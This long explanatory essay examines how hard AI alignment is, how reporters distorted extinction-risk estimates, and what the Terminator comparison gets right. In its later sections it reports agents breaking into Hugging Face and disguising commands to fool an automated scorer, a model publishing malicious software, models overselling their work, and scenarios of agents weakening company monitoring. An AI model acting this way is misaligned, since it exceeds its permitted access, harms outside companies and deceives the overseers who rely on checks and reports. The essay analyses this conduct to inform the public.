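How difficult alignment is and whether anyone will build a superintelligence are separate questions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith splits the alignment problem into two premises, that superintelligent agents might become able to disempower humanity and that they might be motivated to do it. In a talk at the University of Texas at Austin, published as *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) told listeners who found the first premise silly to judge the second as if the first were true. Alignment researchers who call the problem hard are usually talking about the second.

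In the polls described earlier, Quinnipiac, Public First, YouGov and Rethink Priorities did not ask people which of the four claims they think researchers are making.

### The theorems behind the headlines

The claim of impossibility sounds most convincing when it comes with mathematics. The episode description for Yampolskiy's interview on The Great Simplification, *Don't Build Gods*, includes the question of what would change if we knew that safe general superintelligence is "a mathematical impossibility". The futurist Lifeboat Foundation posted a video called *The Man Who Proved We Can't Control AI* (2026). The real theorems in this area are much narrower than these descriptions suggest.

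The oldest result concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program and every input. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Then one could write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code. If H predicts that it will stop, D runs for ever, and if H predicts that it will run for ever, D stops. When D is given its own code, whatever H predicts about D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

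*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) applies the halting problem to harm. For any program T and any input, one can write a new program that first runs T on that input and then does something harmful to humans. The new program does harm exactly when T stops. A perfect harm checker could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

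H. G. Rice proved a more general result in 1953, now called Rice's theorem. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can always decide correctly whether any given program has that property. (Properties of a program's text, such as its length, are easy to check.) Whether a program ever gives a misaligned answer depends only on what it computes, so no general checker for alignment is possible either.

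The theorems are sound, but the word "contained" in the paper's title will mislead most readers into thinking that a superintelligence would break out of any prison. Alfonseca and colleagues define a machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Never switching the machine on would prevent all harm but fail this definition, because it would also prevent harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss sealing a superintelligence inside a Faraday cage, which blocks electrical signals, and their objection is that people would lose its benefits. The theorem is about perfectly separating harmful behaviour from harmless behaviour, and doesn't show whether a machine could escape.

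Yampolskiy does argue that a superintelligence would escape, but for a different reason. Anyone who studies a confined system has to look at its outputs, and he thinks a clever enough system could use them to manipulate that person. This may well be true, but no theorem proves it.

### A safe program that nobody has to check

It may still be possible to build a safe program even though no method can check every program. Suppose harm means an insulin pump delivering more than 10 units in an hour. By Rice's theorem, no checker can correctly determine, for every possible control program, whether it would ever exceed that limit.

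A small outer program can limit the dose from any control program X, even one that nobody has read and an enemy may have written. Once an hour, it requests a dose from X and waits one second for the answer. If X returns a number from 0 to 10, the pump delivers that dose. If X returns a larger number, the pump delivers 10. In every other case, including no answer, it delivers nothing. These cases cover everything X can return, so the pump never delivers more than 10 units in an hour, and the proof requires no knowledge of X. Since X could be any program, this method produces infinitely many safe pumps. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, which rules out a checker that is right about every program but doesn't prevent an engineer from running only programs that come with a proof.

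Melo, Máximo and colleagues make this reply in general form in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024; final version 2025). They agree that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but stress that this result concerns arbitrary AIs. If developers start from components that they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof, every system they build will be safe. In one of their designs, which resembles the pump, a "judge" program inspects each of the AI's outputs, and the system returns a harmless default if the judge rejects one.

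The design depends on the AI always finishing its computation, since the judge can't inspect an answer that never comes. The pump's one-second limit ensures this. An ordinary neural network finishes after a fixed number of steps, but Melo and colleagues point out that a language model run in a loop as an agent may never stop. A judge that approves each of the agent's outputs separately also hasn't judged their combined effect. Melo and colleagues propose forcing every system into a final state after a limited number of steps, which would rule out the long-running, open-ended agents that companies are trying to build.

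Some critics correctly object that the theorems apply only to idealised machines with unlimited memory, whereas real computers are finite. In principle one could test a finite system on every possible input, but this is impractical because an input of 300 bits, fewer than 40 characters of ordinary text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### What remains of the worry

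The pump's outer program could still kill a patient, because it would deliver ten units of insulin even if the patient's blood sugar was already low. Doctors could write a better rule for a pump, but a superintelligence could act in the world in countless ways, and somebody would have to write a program that recognises every harmful act. Melo and colleagues assume that such a program exists and admit that defining it would be the main difficulty in practice. The proof also assumes that X can do nothing except return a number, whereas a superintelligence might find a fault in the outer program or persuade the person who maintains it to change it.

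Developers train today's AI systems first and then try to find out what they have made, which is much closer to checking an arbitrary program than to building a safe one from proven parts. Alfonseca and colleagues had already considered the reply that engineers can prove things about restricted kinds of program, as they do for train scheduling. They answered that the restrictions would defeat the purpose, because people want a superintelligence to work on problems such as epidemics and poverty, with the state of the whole world as its input.

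The paper's conclusion is more modest than its title. It points out that nobody has proved that launching a phone application won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people use their phones confidently. The paper says it is "not obvious" whether the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and that computability theory cannot answer the question. The theory establishes only that one AI cannot guarantee zero risk from another.

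Yampolskiy also argues that any risk above zero is too much, because a small risk repeated for ever becomes a certainty. If the chance of a fatal failure stays at 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in a thousand years is about 63 per cent. If it instead began at 0.1 per cent and halved every year, the total risk over all future time would be below 0.2 per cent. Yampolskiy expects the risk to rise, since the system keeps getting smarter while the people overseeing it do not. The disagreement is about how the risk would change over time, and the theorems of Turing and Rice are not relevant to that question.

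### Do polite chatbots show that the problem is solved?

The opposite mistake starts from the fact that chatbots are helpful and usually do as people ask. The newsletter writer SE Gyges made the best-argued version of this case in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* (November 2026). Gyges writes that AI "pretty much does what people tell it to do", and that alignment was supposed to be a hard problem but isn't, or maybe is "just not a hard problem anymore" because the work on it succeeded. Smarter models are also better at working out what people really want. Gyges adds that people can always unplug a rogue system, which is a separate argument.

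Much of this disagreement is about evidence, some of which supports Gyges. Pachocki and Windows on Theory both report that newer models are better aligned. But the problem researchers call unsolved is aligning a superintelligence, which nobody has built. Readers who think these warnings are about whether today's chatbots follow instructions have misread them. Hubinger, for one, worries about future systems but considers today's models low risk, so he and Gyges could agree about current chatbots.

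Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal people set for it. Value alignment is whether it holds to a set of principles and acts reasonably in unfamiliar situations or under conflicting instructions. Most of what Gyges describes is goal alignment, while Pachocki's long-term worry is about value alignment.

The hacking incidents of summer 2026 illustrate the difference. Gyges points out that developers had told the models to hack, and that the models only hacked the wrong things, "which is a reasonable mistake". Marks wrote that the models broke into real companies "even though no one asked them to do this". Both descriptions are accurate, because the developers wanted the models to hack inside a test, but the models hacked outside it. Pachocki notes that OpenAI's agents, which broke into the AI company Hugging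 Face, followed a rule against manipulating people but did not apply the spirit of what they had learned in other settings to avoid actions that were plainly out of bounds. He calls this kind of generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment, and says nobody has a satisfactory theory of it.

In experiments Anthropic published in May 2026, researchers tried to reduce bad behaviour in a test that places models in fictional dilemmas. Training a model on examples close to the test lowered the rate of bad behaviour there, but separate automated audits showed no improvement. The researchers considered such training risky because it leaves most of the problem in place and spoils a test that could have revealed it. A developer who looked only at the test score would have concluded that the model was aligned.

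Other training carried over much better. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how its AI model Claude should behave, improved behaviour in tests that looked nothing like the training material. So did training on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably and on simple conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical difficulty. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, and the best results came from teaching the model to explain why some actions are better than others. These findings count against the claim that alignment training only teaches models to pass tests, though they also show that training can look successful when it isn't.

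A second study from the same month, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), explains how that can happen. The researchers trained models on invented documents discussing a "model spec", a written description of how a model should behave, before giving them the usual alignment training. Models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed. The same examples of good conduct are therefore compatible with more than one set of values, and an observer cannot tell which set a model has by seeing it behave well in familiar situations. The method also gave developers a new way to influence a model's values, and the researchers used it to reduce misbehaviour substantially.

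Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes, from its author's own experience, current AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and report that they have finished when they clearly haven't. This happens mostly on large or difficult tasks. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe or a polite email would rarely see it, so people who use AI only for easy tasks have the most reason to think it is well aligned.

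Developers can try to compensate for weak generalisation by monitoring what models do. OpenAI has mainly done this by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers avoid training on that text so that models have no incentive to conceal their reasoning. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He hopes researchers can repair the method, and expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how far developers can trust monitoring.

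## What does a 10 per cent chance of extinction mean?

Hubinger's admission that Anthropic is "not clearly on track" to solve alignment came with an estimate of the risk of extinction, which spread further than the admission. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. He wrote on X that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". In a further post, which NDTV also printed, he said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Coxon's post had passed 150 million views by 10 September, according to *The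 AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

Coxon and Hubinger made different claims. Coxon described what other people believe, gave no probability, and named a date at most a little over four years away. Hubinger gave his own probability for a period that runs to 2036, but he presented it as agreement with Coxon, so reporters understandably blended the two. Their colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, then offered a third version. He said that developers believe AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and that this could happen in the next few years.

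### How reporters changed the claim

Many outlets copied Hubinger's figure correctly. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept "more than" in the headline, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) excerpted a BBC report that kept both "greater than" and "within the next decade". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped "more than". ">10%" is a lower bound, so Hubinger's private estimate could be 11 per cent or 60, whereas "10%" sounds like a best guess. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* went further and called the figure "a precise probability". It also described Hubinger as a former employee, though he still works at Anthropic.

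Maxwell's opening sentence also added the condition "without proper safeguards" to the claim that AI could kill everyone. Neither of Hubinger's posts contains those words. His estimate covers every way the decade might go, including those in which safeguards work. Maxwell embedded Hubinger's original post further down, so readers who got that far could have spotted the difference.

News reports changed the dates more than any other detail. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Coxon, Hubinger and Marks accurately, including their three different time frames, but opened by describing all three as warning of destruction "this decade". Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, made the opposite mistake by attributing Hubinger's date to Coxon, and also wrongly called Coxon a safety researcher. Williamson (2026),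 in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'*, put "within a decade" inside the quotation marks, although Coxon's post, which the article quotes, reads "by the end of the decade". The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) used "within the decade" in its summary and "within the next decade" in its text, as if they meant the same thing.

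Some reporters also changed whose belief it was. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), a Wall Street Journal reporter turned Hubinger's "I personally think" into "We think". The presenter then mentioned a "roughly 10 percent chance" and seemed to credit it to Coxon. A Fortune article (2026) instead softened Coxon's claim to a belief among some people in AI development that AI could "threaten human life", a phrase that would also fit an accident that killed a dozen people.

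None of these versions turned Hubinger's estimate into a certainty. The PBS presenter also explained that the warnings describe a chain of events involving a far more capable future system, not a chatbot that is out to kill everybody. His guest pointed out that the researchers were not necessarily calling the outcome highly probable.

### A judgement, not a measured frequency

Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* includes a joke that Hubinger's figure was slightly below the New York Jets' odds of reaching the 2026 playoffs. But football odds are based on decades of results, and anyone can check them. If a forecaster's odds are accurate, about one in ten of the teams given a 10 per cent chance should make the playoffs. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way, because it has no past cases and would leave no one to do the checking.

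A lecturer at UC San Diego asks students whether estimates of AI doom are frequentist probabilities or Bayesian beliefs. A frequentist probability is how often something happens over many repetitions. A Bayesian belief is a degree of confidence, which a person should revise as evidence comes in. Hubinger's estimate can only be a Bayesian belief. Geoffrey Hinton gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, and says such numbers are "all just gut feelings".

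Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) argues that inside the labs, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. To people outside, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

Suppose one aircraft has crashed on 100 of its 1,000 flights. Another has never flown, and its engineers, who know little about it, guess that it has a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Ten safe flights would barely change the estimate for the first aircraft, from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent (100 crashes in 1,010 flights). If the engineers' guess carried only as much weight as one crash in ten flights, ten safe flights would halve the estimate for the second, to 5 per cent. The second estimate is much flimsier, but a passenger who has to decide today whether to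 board has as much reason to refuse one aircraft as the other. I would therefore not call the public's alarm about a 10 per cent chance of extinction a misreading, though people would be misreading the figure if they thought researchers had calculated it from past cases.

### Two calculations

If the chance of extinction is the same every year and comes to 10 per cent over ten years, the yearly chance *r* satisfies (1 − *r*)^10 = 0.9, so *r* is about 1.05 per cent. At that rate, the risk by the end of 2030 would be about 4.4 per cent. A reader of the merged headlines might instead place the whole 10 per cent before 2031, which would require a yearly risk of about 2.4 per cent. Confusing "this decade" with "the next decade" therefore more than doubles the implied yearly risk.

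Spreading the risk evenly over the years is only a convenience. Hubinger considers present models low-risk but worries about superintelligence, so on his view the annual risk should be far below 1 per cent now and far above it once a superintelligent system exists.

The second calculation breaks the estimate into steps. The numbers here are invented for illustration, since Hubinger's posts did not include a breakdown:

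| Step | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| Somebody builds superintelligence within ten years | 0.5 |
| If so, it escapes human control | 0.4 |
| If so, everyone dies | 0.5 |
| All three happen | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10 |

If a reader assumes that somebody will build the system, the first factor becomes 1 and the answer doubles to 20 per cent. Both answers follow from the same beliefs, so somebody who says "10 per cent" about the next decade and "20 per cent if we build it" has not changed their mind, though a headline could easily suggest otherwise.

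Maxwell's phrase "without proper safeguards" causes the same problem in reverse. Suppose there is an even chance that developers will have proper safeguards, and that these would remove the risk entirely. A 10 per cent risk without safeguards would then be 5 per cent overall, half the minimum that Hubinger gave. For the overall risk to match Hubinger's minimum of 10 per cent, the risk without safeguards would have to be 20 per cent.

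### Extinction, takeover and disempowerment

Dropping the last step of the chain also gives 20 per cent, but this is the chance that AI escapes human control, whether or not people survive. Estimates of "doom" often differ because people are estimating the chances of different events.

Reporters have attached Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent estimate to different outcomes. TechSpot reported it in 2025 as the chance of AI eventually taking control from humans. In September 2026 Axios reported it as the chance of extinction, while an article in Fortune (2026) gave it as the odds of an "AI-driven catastrophe". Hinton may have contributed to this. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he told the BBC that 10 per cent seemed "a not unreasonable estimate" for extinction, which is within his range for losing control. Unless he thinks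 that losing control nearly always means death, his figure for extinction should probably be lower than his figure for losing control.

The questions in the largest survey of experts had the same problem. In the autumn of 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". The median answer was 5 per cent. People often quote this as the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction, but the question also covered futures in which everyone survives under machine rule.

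Another group in the survey estimated the chance of the same outcome arising specifically from human inability to control AI. Their median was 10 per cent, double the median for the outcome from any cause. The two medians are inconsistent, because an outcome can't be more likely from one particular cause than from any cause. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Since the wording of a question can double the estimate, differences of a few percentage points should not be given much weight.

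### Paul Christiano's November estimate

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, has been unusually explicit about his terms. Opening a series of lectures in Toronto in November, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In the definition that followed, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge on Earth, and people who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards. By "high", he meant roughly a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible, and he hoped that governments would lower the risk by slowing development.

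Wells reported all this but still gave his article the subtitle "AI will probably kill most of us", which doesn't follow. If the chance of a takeover is 50 per cent and the chance of mass death in a takeover is, say, 60 per cent, the chance of mass death from a takeover is 30 per cent, and only on the fastest path. Christiano came closer to Wells's claim when he said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. But the most likely cause can still have a less than 50 per cent chance. Heart disease is the leading cause of death in the United States but accounts for only about one death in five.

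A week later, in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that the situation looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly worse than 10 per cent if developers moved at full speed without precautions. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, presents this comparison as an estimate. Someone who says "more like 10 than 1" is choosing between orders of magnitude, and might accept 5 per cent. The article itself quotes the whole sentence and notes that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

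Christiano's two figures are reasonably consistent. If the risk is constant, a 50 per cent chance over three years is about 21 per cent a year, which is "significantly more" than 10. Both figures describe the full-speed case. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) kept that condition in its full headline. Mowshowitz (2026) also kept it in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, but changed the outcome from a takeover to things ending "disastrously".

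Christiano had written in September that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and that if this happens, "most people could die". Semafor printed only the last four words and left out both conditions.

### What people hear in "unlikely" and "high risk"

Leaving out the numbers would not solve the problem. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported Christiano's "high risk" without the definition or the coin flip, so a reader could take it to mean anything from 5 to 90 per cent.

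The psychologist David Budescu has studied this kind of vagueness in climate reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses a fixed vocabulary, in which "very likely" means a probability above 90 per cent, "unlikely" means below 33 and "very unlikely" means below 10. Budescu and colleagues gave volunteers sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed (*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, 2009). The volunteers' answers were much closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, varied widely, and were related to what people already thought about climate change. In 2014 Budescu's team found the same shift towards 50 per cent in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numbers alongside the words, as in "very unlikely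 (less than 10%)".

In the panel's vocabulary, a 12 per cent chance of extinction is "unlikely" and Christiano's coin flip is "about as likely as not". Either could reasonably be called a high risk, because people use "risk" for the size of a harm as well as for its probability. If the climate results carry over to AI, a reader who hears only "unlikely" will imagine a larger chance than the speaker meant, and one who hears "very likely" will imagine a smaller one. The polls described earlier have the same weakness, since there is no agreed probability for the "moderate" chance that Landymore reported.

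### "AI 2027" as a date for the end of the world

A detailed story can mislead in a similar way. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, narrates month by month how AI might come to automate its own development. In one of its two endings, the companies keep racing and AI wipes out humanity around 2030, while in the other, people slow down and keep control. Someone who cites it as a prediction that AI will kill everyone in 2027 has the date wrong and ignores the second ending.

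The title made this misreading easy. Kokotajlo has explained that 2027 was his most likely single year for the crucial advances, but that his median, the date by which he thought they were as likely as not to have happened, was later. Suppose a forecaster gives 10 per cent to 2026, 20 to 2027, 15 to 2028, 10 to 2029 and the remaining 45 to later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that the event happens by the end of 2027 is only 30 per cent, and it does not pass 50 per cent until 2029.

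In late 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and moved his estimate to around 2030. In January 2026 the Guardian reported in a headline that a leading AI expert "delays timeline" for AI's possible destruction of humanity, which implied that the event had been scheduled. Forecasters should revise their estimates when they get new evidence, but to anyone who had taken 2027 as a fixed date, the revision looked like a failed prediction.

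### Should anyone publish such numbers?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls estimating the chance of annihilation "useless". He complains that people mean very different things by existential risk, though he credits Hubinger with being clear. He thinks life inside the labs distorts their employees' forecasts, and that nobody has shown recursive self-improvement will have the effects they fear. He also objects on political grounds that talk of extinction gives people who oppose all safety work an excuse, and crowds out those who worry about cyberattacks or biological weapons but not about the end of humanity.

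The spread of published estimates supports him. Axios lists estimates ranging from Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent to the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. If the evidence settled the matter, informed people would not differ by this much, so a single figure is better evidence of what its author believes than of what will happen.

But Lambert himself makes an estimate when he puts the chance of complete extinction so low that it "isn't worth discussing". Anyone who decides whether to build, fund or regulate advanced AI relies on some such judgement, and leaving it unstated makes it harder for others to challenge without making it better grounded. The Next Web adds that Hubinger's figure was news, whether or not it is correct, because the person whose job is to work on the problem was willing to give it in his own name.

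I think this reply justifies publishing the number, but not publishing it alone. Lambert's main disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, which affects the first step of the chain above. If he put that step at 0.01 and left the others unchanged, the result would be 0.2 per cent instead of 10, and both sides would know to argue about how fast AI can improve itself.

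## Does the danger depend on AI being evil, conscious or impossible to switch off?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within days some people were calling 22 July "Skynet Day", after the computer system that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) also mentions HAL 9000, the computer that decides to kill the astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* that work out how to open a door.

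A probability of extinction, such as Hubinger's, doesn't explain how the disaster would happen, and people can easily fill that gap with *The Terminator*. In the popular version of that story, the machine is conscious, hates people, revolts suddenly and fights with robot bodies. Someone who finds any of this silly may reject the warnings too, so it matters which of these features the warnings depend on.

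### A wrong goal is enough

In the Greek myth, King Midas asked a god to make everything he touched turn to gold. The god, who bore him no ill will, granted exactly what he had asked for, but Midas had not wanted his food to turn to gold too. In *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2026) applies the story to an advanced AI that acts on a badly thought-out prompt.

The myth is simpler than the alignment argument because Midas chose his own wish. Researchers worry at least as much that training will produce a goal nobody chose, as happened with the agent that ignored the coin once researchers had moved it. In Ovid's version, the god also lets Midas wash the power off in a river, whereas people who warn about superintelligence fear that nobody could undo a mistake with it.

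A machine can be dangerous without malice. Suppose it rates each plan by adding the plan's score on the task to *w* times the plan's effect on people, where *w* is how much the machine cares about them. A machine that hates people has a negative *w*. An indifferent one has a *w* of zero, so it will choose a harmful plan if that plan scores highest on the task.

| Plan | Task score | Effect on people | Total, *w* = −0.2 | Total, *w* = 0 | Total, *w* = 0.01 | Total, *w* = 0.1 |
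| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful work | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Harmful shortcut | 95 | −100 | 115 | 95 | 94 | 85 |
| Cruelty | 80 | −200 | 120 | 80 | 78 | 60 |

The hateful machine chooses cruelty even though it makes the machine worse at its task. The indifferent machine never does that, but it takes the harmful shortcut because the shortcut scores five points more. A machine that cares slightly about the harm does the same. A machine chooses the careful plan only if *w*, the weight it gives to harm, is above 0.05, which is the five points gained divided by the hundred points of harm. An optimist can accept this and still expect training to push *w* well past the threshold, or doubt that harmful plans would often score better.

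The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and would not try to exterminate people "deliberately". In the terms of the table, he expects *w* to rise with intelligence. The usual reply is that an AI could understand what people value without caring about it, as a good con artist does. The word "deliberately" also leaves out the shortcut. But Franzen addresses more than the film version of the danger, since he also mentions accidental destruction and argues that people would have comparably powerful, well-aligned AIs on their side. His argument about aligned AIs would apply equally to an indifferent machine.

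### Does a dangerous AI have to be conscious?

In *Terminator 2*, Skynet becomes "self aware" at 2:14 in the morning and the fighting starts straight afterwards, so a viewer could easily conclude that becoming self-aware made it dangerous. The phrase can mean subjective experience, such as feeling pain or seeing red, or it can mean situational awareness, which is a system's knowledge of itself and its surroundings, including whether somebody can switch it off. The alignment argument requires some situational awareness, because a planner can't work around an off-switch it has no information about, but it doesn't require subjective experience. A chess program, for example, protects its king without feeling anything, as far as anyone knows.

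Many members of the public connect subjective experience in AI with danger. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, both in May 2024. Among the public, 59 per cent agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14 per cent disagreed. Among the researchers, 46 per cent agreed and 25 per cent disagreed. The median estimate of the chance that any AI already had such experience was 5 per cent among the public and 1 per cent among the researchers.

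Someone who believes that conscious AI is more dangerous than unconscious AI, and that today's AI is almost certainly not conscious, might feel safe for now, but could also still fear unconscious AI. The survey doesn't show how many people feel safe for this reason, because Dreksler and colleagues did not ask whether an AI without experience could be dangerous.

Another result comes closer to a real misconception. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to reach human level as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. No task on the list seemed to most of the researchers to require it. If demanding work did require experience, unconscious machines would fall far short of superintelligence, and the warnings would rest on a false premise. Someone who dismissed the warnings for this reason would be disagreeing about what machines can do, based on a view of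 the mind that most of the surveyed researchers reject.

The same reasoning appears in the comments that Rethink Priorities collected from people who rejected the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. Among the 5 per cent who said that AI was not capable of such harm, one thought it would have no reason to take over because "they don't experience actual emotion". Others thought it wasn't intelligent enough, which someone can believe while understanding the warning. Most of the 8.8 per cent who expected AI to stay under human control treated this as a fact about machines ("AI will always rely on humans"), while a smaller number expected regulators to keep it under control. Only the first of these two views conflicts with how developers train modern AI, since the second is a political forecast that may turn out to be right.

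### Robot bodies and sudden revolts

A US congressman who favours light regulation recently acknowledged that AI could do serious harm, but ruled out a takeover by "an army of evil robots". In *Domination*, Matthew Butterick calls the assumption behind such remarks the Skynet fallacy. Building humanoid soldiers would be a complicated and expensive way to fight, so an AI with limited resources would choose something simpler and cheaper.

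The summer's break-ins showed how much software can do without a body. In one of them, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 did what a human intruder would also have done entirely from a keyboard. It tried to publish a malicious software package, which required an account. The account required an email address, and the email address required a phone number. The model failed to get money for the number, so it found a free email provider that didn't require one. It then published the package, and 15 real computer systems installed it.

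An AI would still need physical means to cause extinction, and two people in the Rethink Priorities survey asked how it could do that without a body. The warnings need to answer this question. The usual answer is that an AI could get people to act for it by paying, persuading or deceiving them, or could use machinery already connected to computers. How easily it could do this is open to dispute, and the break-ins don't settle it.

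The danger doesn't depend on a sudden revolt either. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, has described a slower route in which agents establish a hidden presence inside an AI company, weaken its monitoring and draw in newer models, while the company hands them more of its work. The agents could seize what she calls hard power only after governments and armies had come to depend on those systems. Some readers thought she was predicting a takeover within six months. She had written that agents would probably be able to establish the hidden presence, the first step, by then, and she added an explanation after people asked.

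### The case for the comparison with *The Terminator*

Most people who explain AI risk for a living reject the comparison with *The Terminator*. In a 2018 interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article, and said nobody sane on his side expected machines to develop a basic desire to hurt people. The journalist Kelsey Piper told a podcast in 2021 that AI risk doesn't look much like the film, in which, as she remembered it, "the robots develop a deep loathing for humanity".

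In an Effective Altruism Forum essay, *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, the pseudonymous writer skluug quotes all three and points out that they have the plot wrong. Skynet doesn't hate anyone. In the first film, it decides to exterminate humanity because it sees everyone as a threat, including the people on its own side. In the second, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. HAL similarly turns on its crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would endanger the mission. These are stories about instrumental convergence, which the critics say the film leaves out. skluug suspects that people are confusing Skynet with *The Matrix*, where a machine gives an angry speech comparing humanity to a plague.

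skluug has answers to other objections as well. The time travel is absurd, but people who ask whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* aren't asking about time travel. The film gives humanity a roughly fair fight, which a superintelligence would not, but that would make the real danger worse than the film. Denying the likeness also sounds evasive. A speaker who says "it's nothing like that" and goes on to describe machines killing everyone will leave the audience wondering whether they have misunderstood.

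The films' dialogue supports skluug on the motive. But the effect of a comparison depends on what listeners remember, and the essay is itself good evidence that they remember something else. If Piper, who covers the subject professionally, remembered loathing robots, most listeners probably will too, and the comparison will then suggest to them the malice that the script left out. The film also ties the danger to a moment of awakening, which the essay doesn't discuss.

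Another of its examples shows that rejecting the film can mislead too. The journalist Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox that an AI disaster wouldn't look like *The Terminator*, and described a scenario by Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence. Matthews took this to mean influence by persuasion, but Christiano later confirmed that this was a mistake and that he had meant to include control of the military. Matthews made the warning milder than it was, perhaps because he was looking for a contrast with the film.

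A speaker could avoid both errors by saying that the AI in the claim has the same motive as Skynet, but that the claim doesn't involve hatred, androids or a single day of judgment.

### What the AI agents did in 2026

The AI companies kept detailed records of the agents' messages and actions, so investigators could check for malice or rebellion instead of guessing.

In the larger case, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days in July, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were trying to beat a test of hacking skill. They had already found a way to get the answers, but believed that an automated scorer would check how they had done so. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking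 for information about the scorer so that they could fool it. Cotra, whose team at the nonprofit METR worked with Redwood Research, had expected to find them stealing the answers.

In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Cotra's team studied, an OpenAI agent disguised which command it was running. Cotra stresses that the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not human investigators, though the same tricks would have affected records that humans read.

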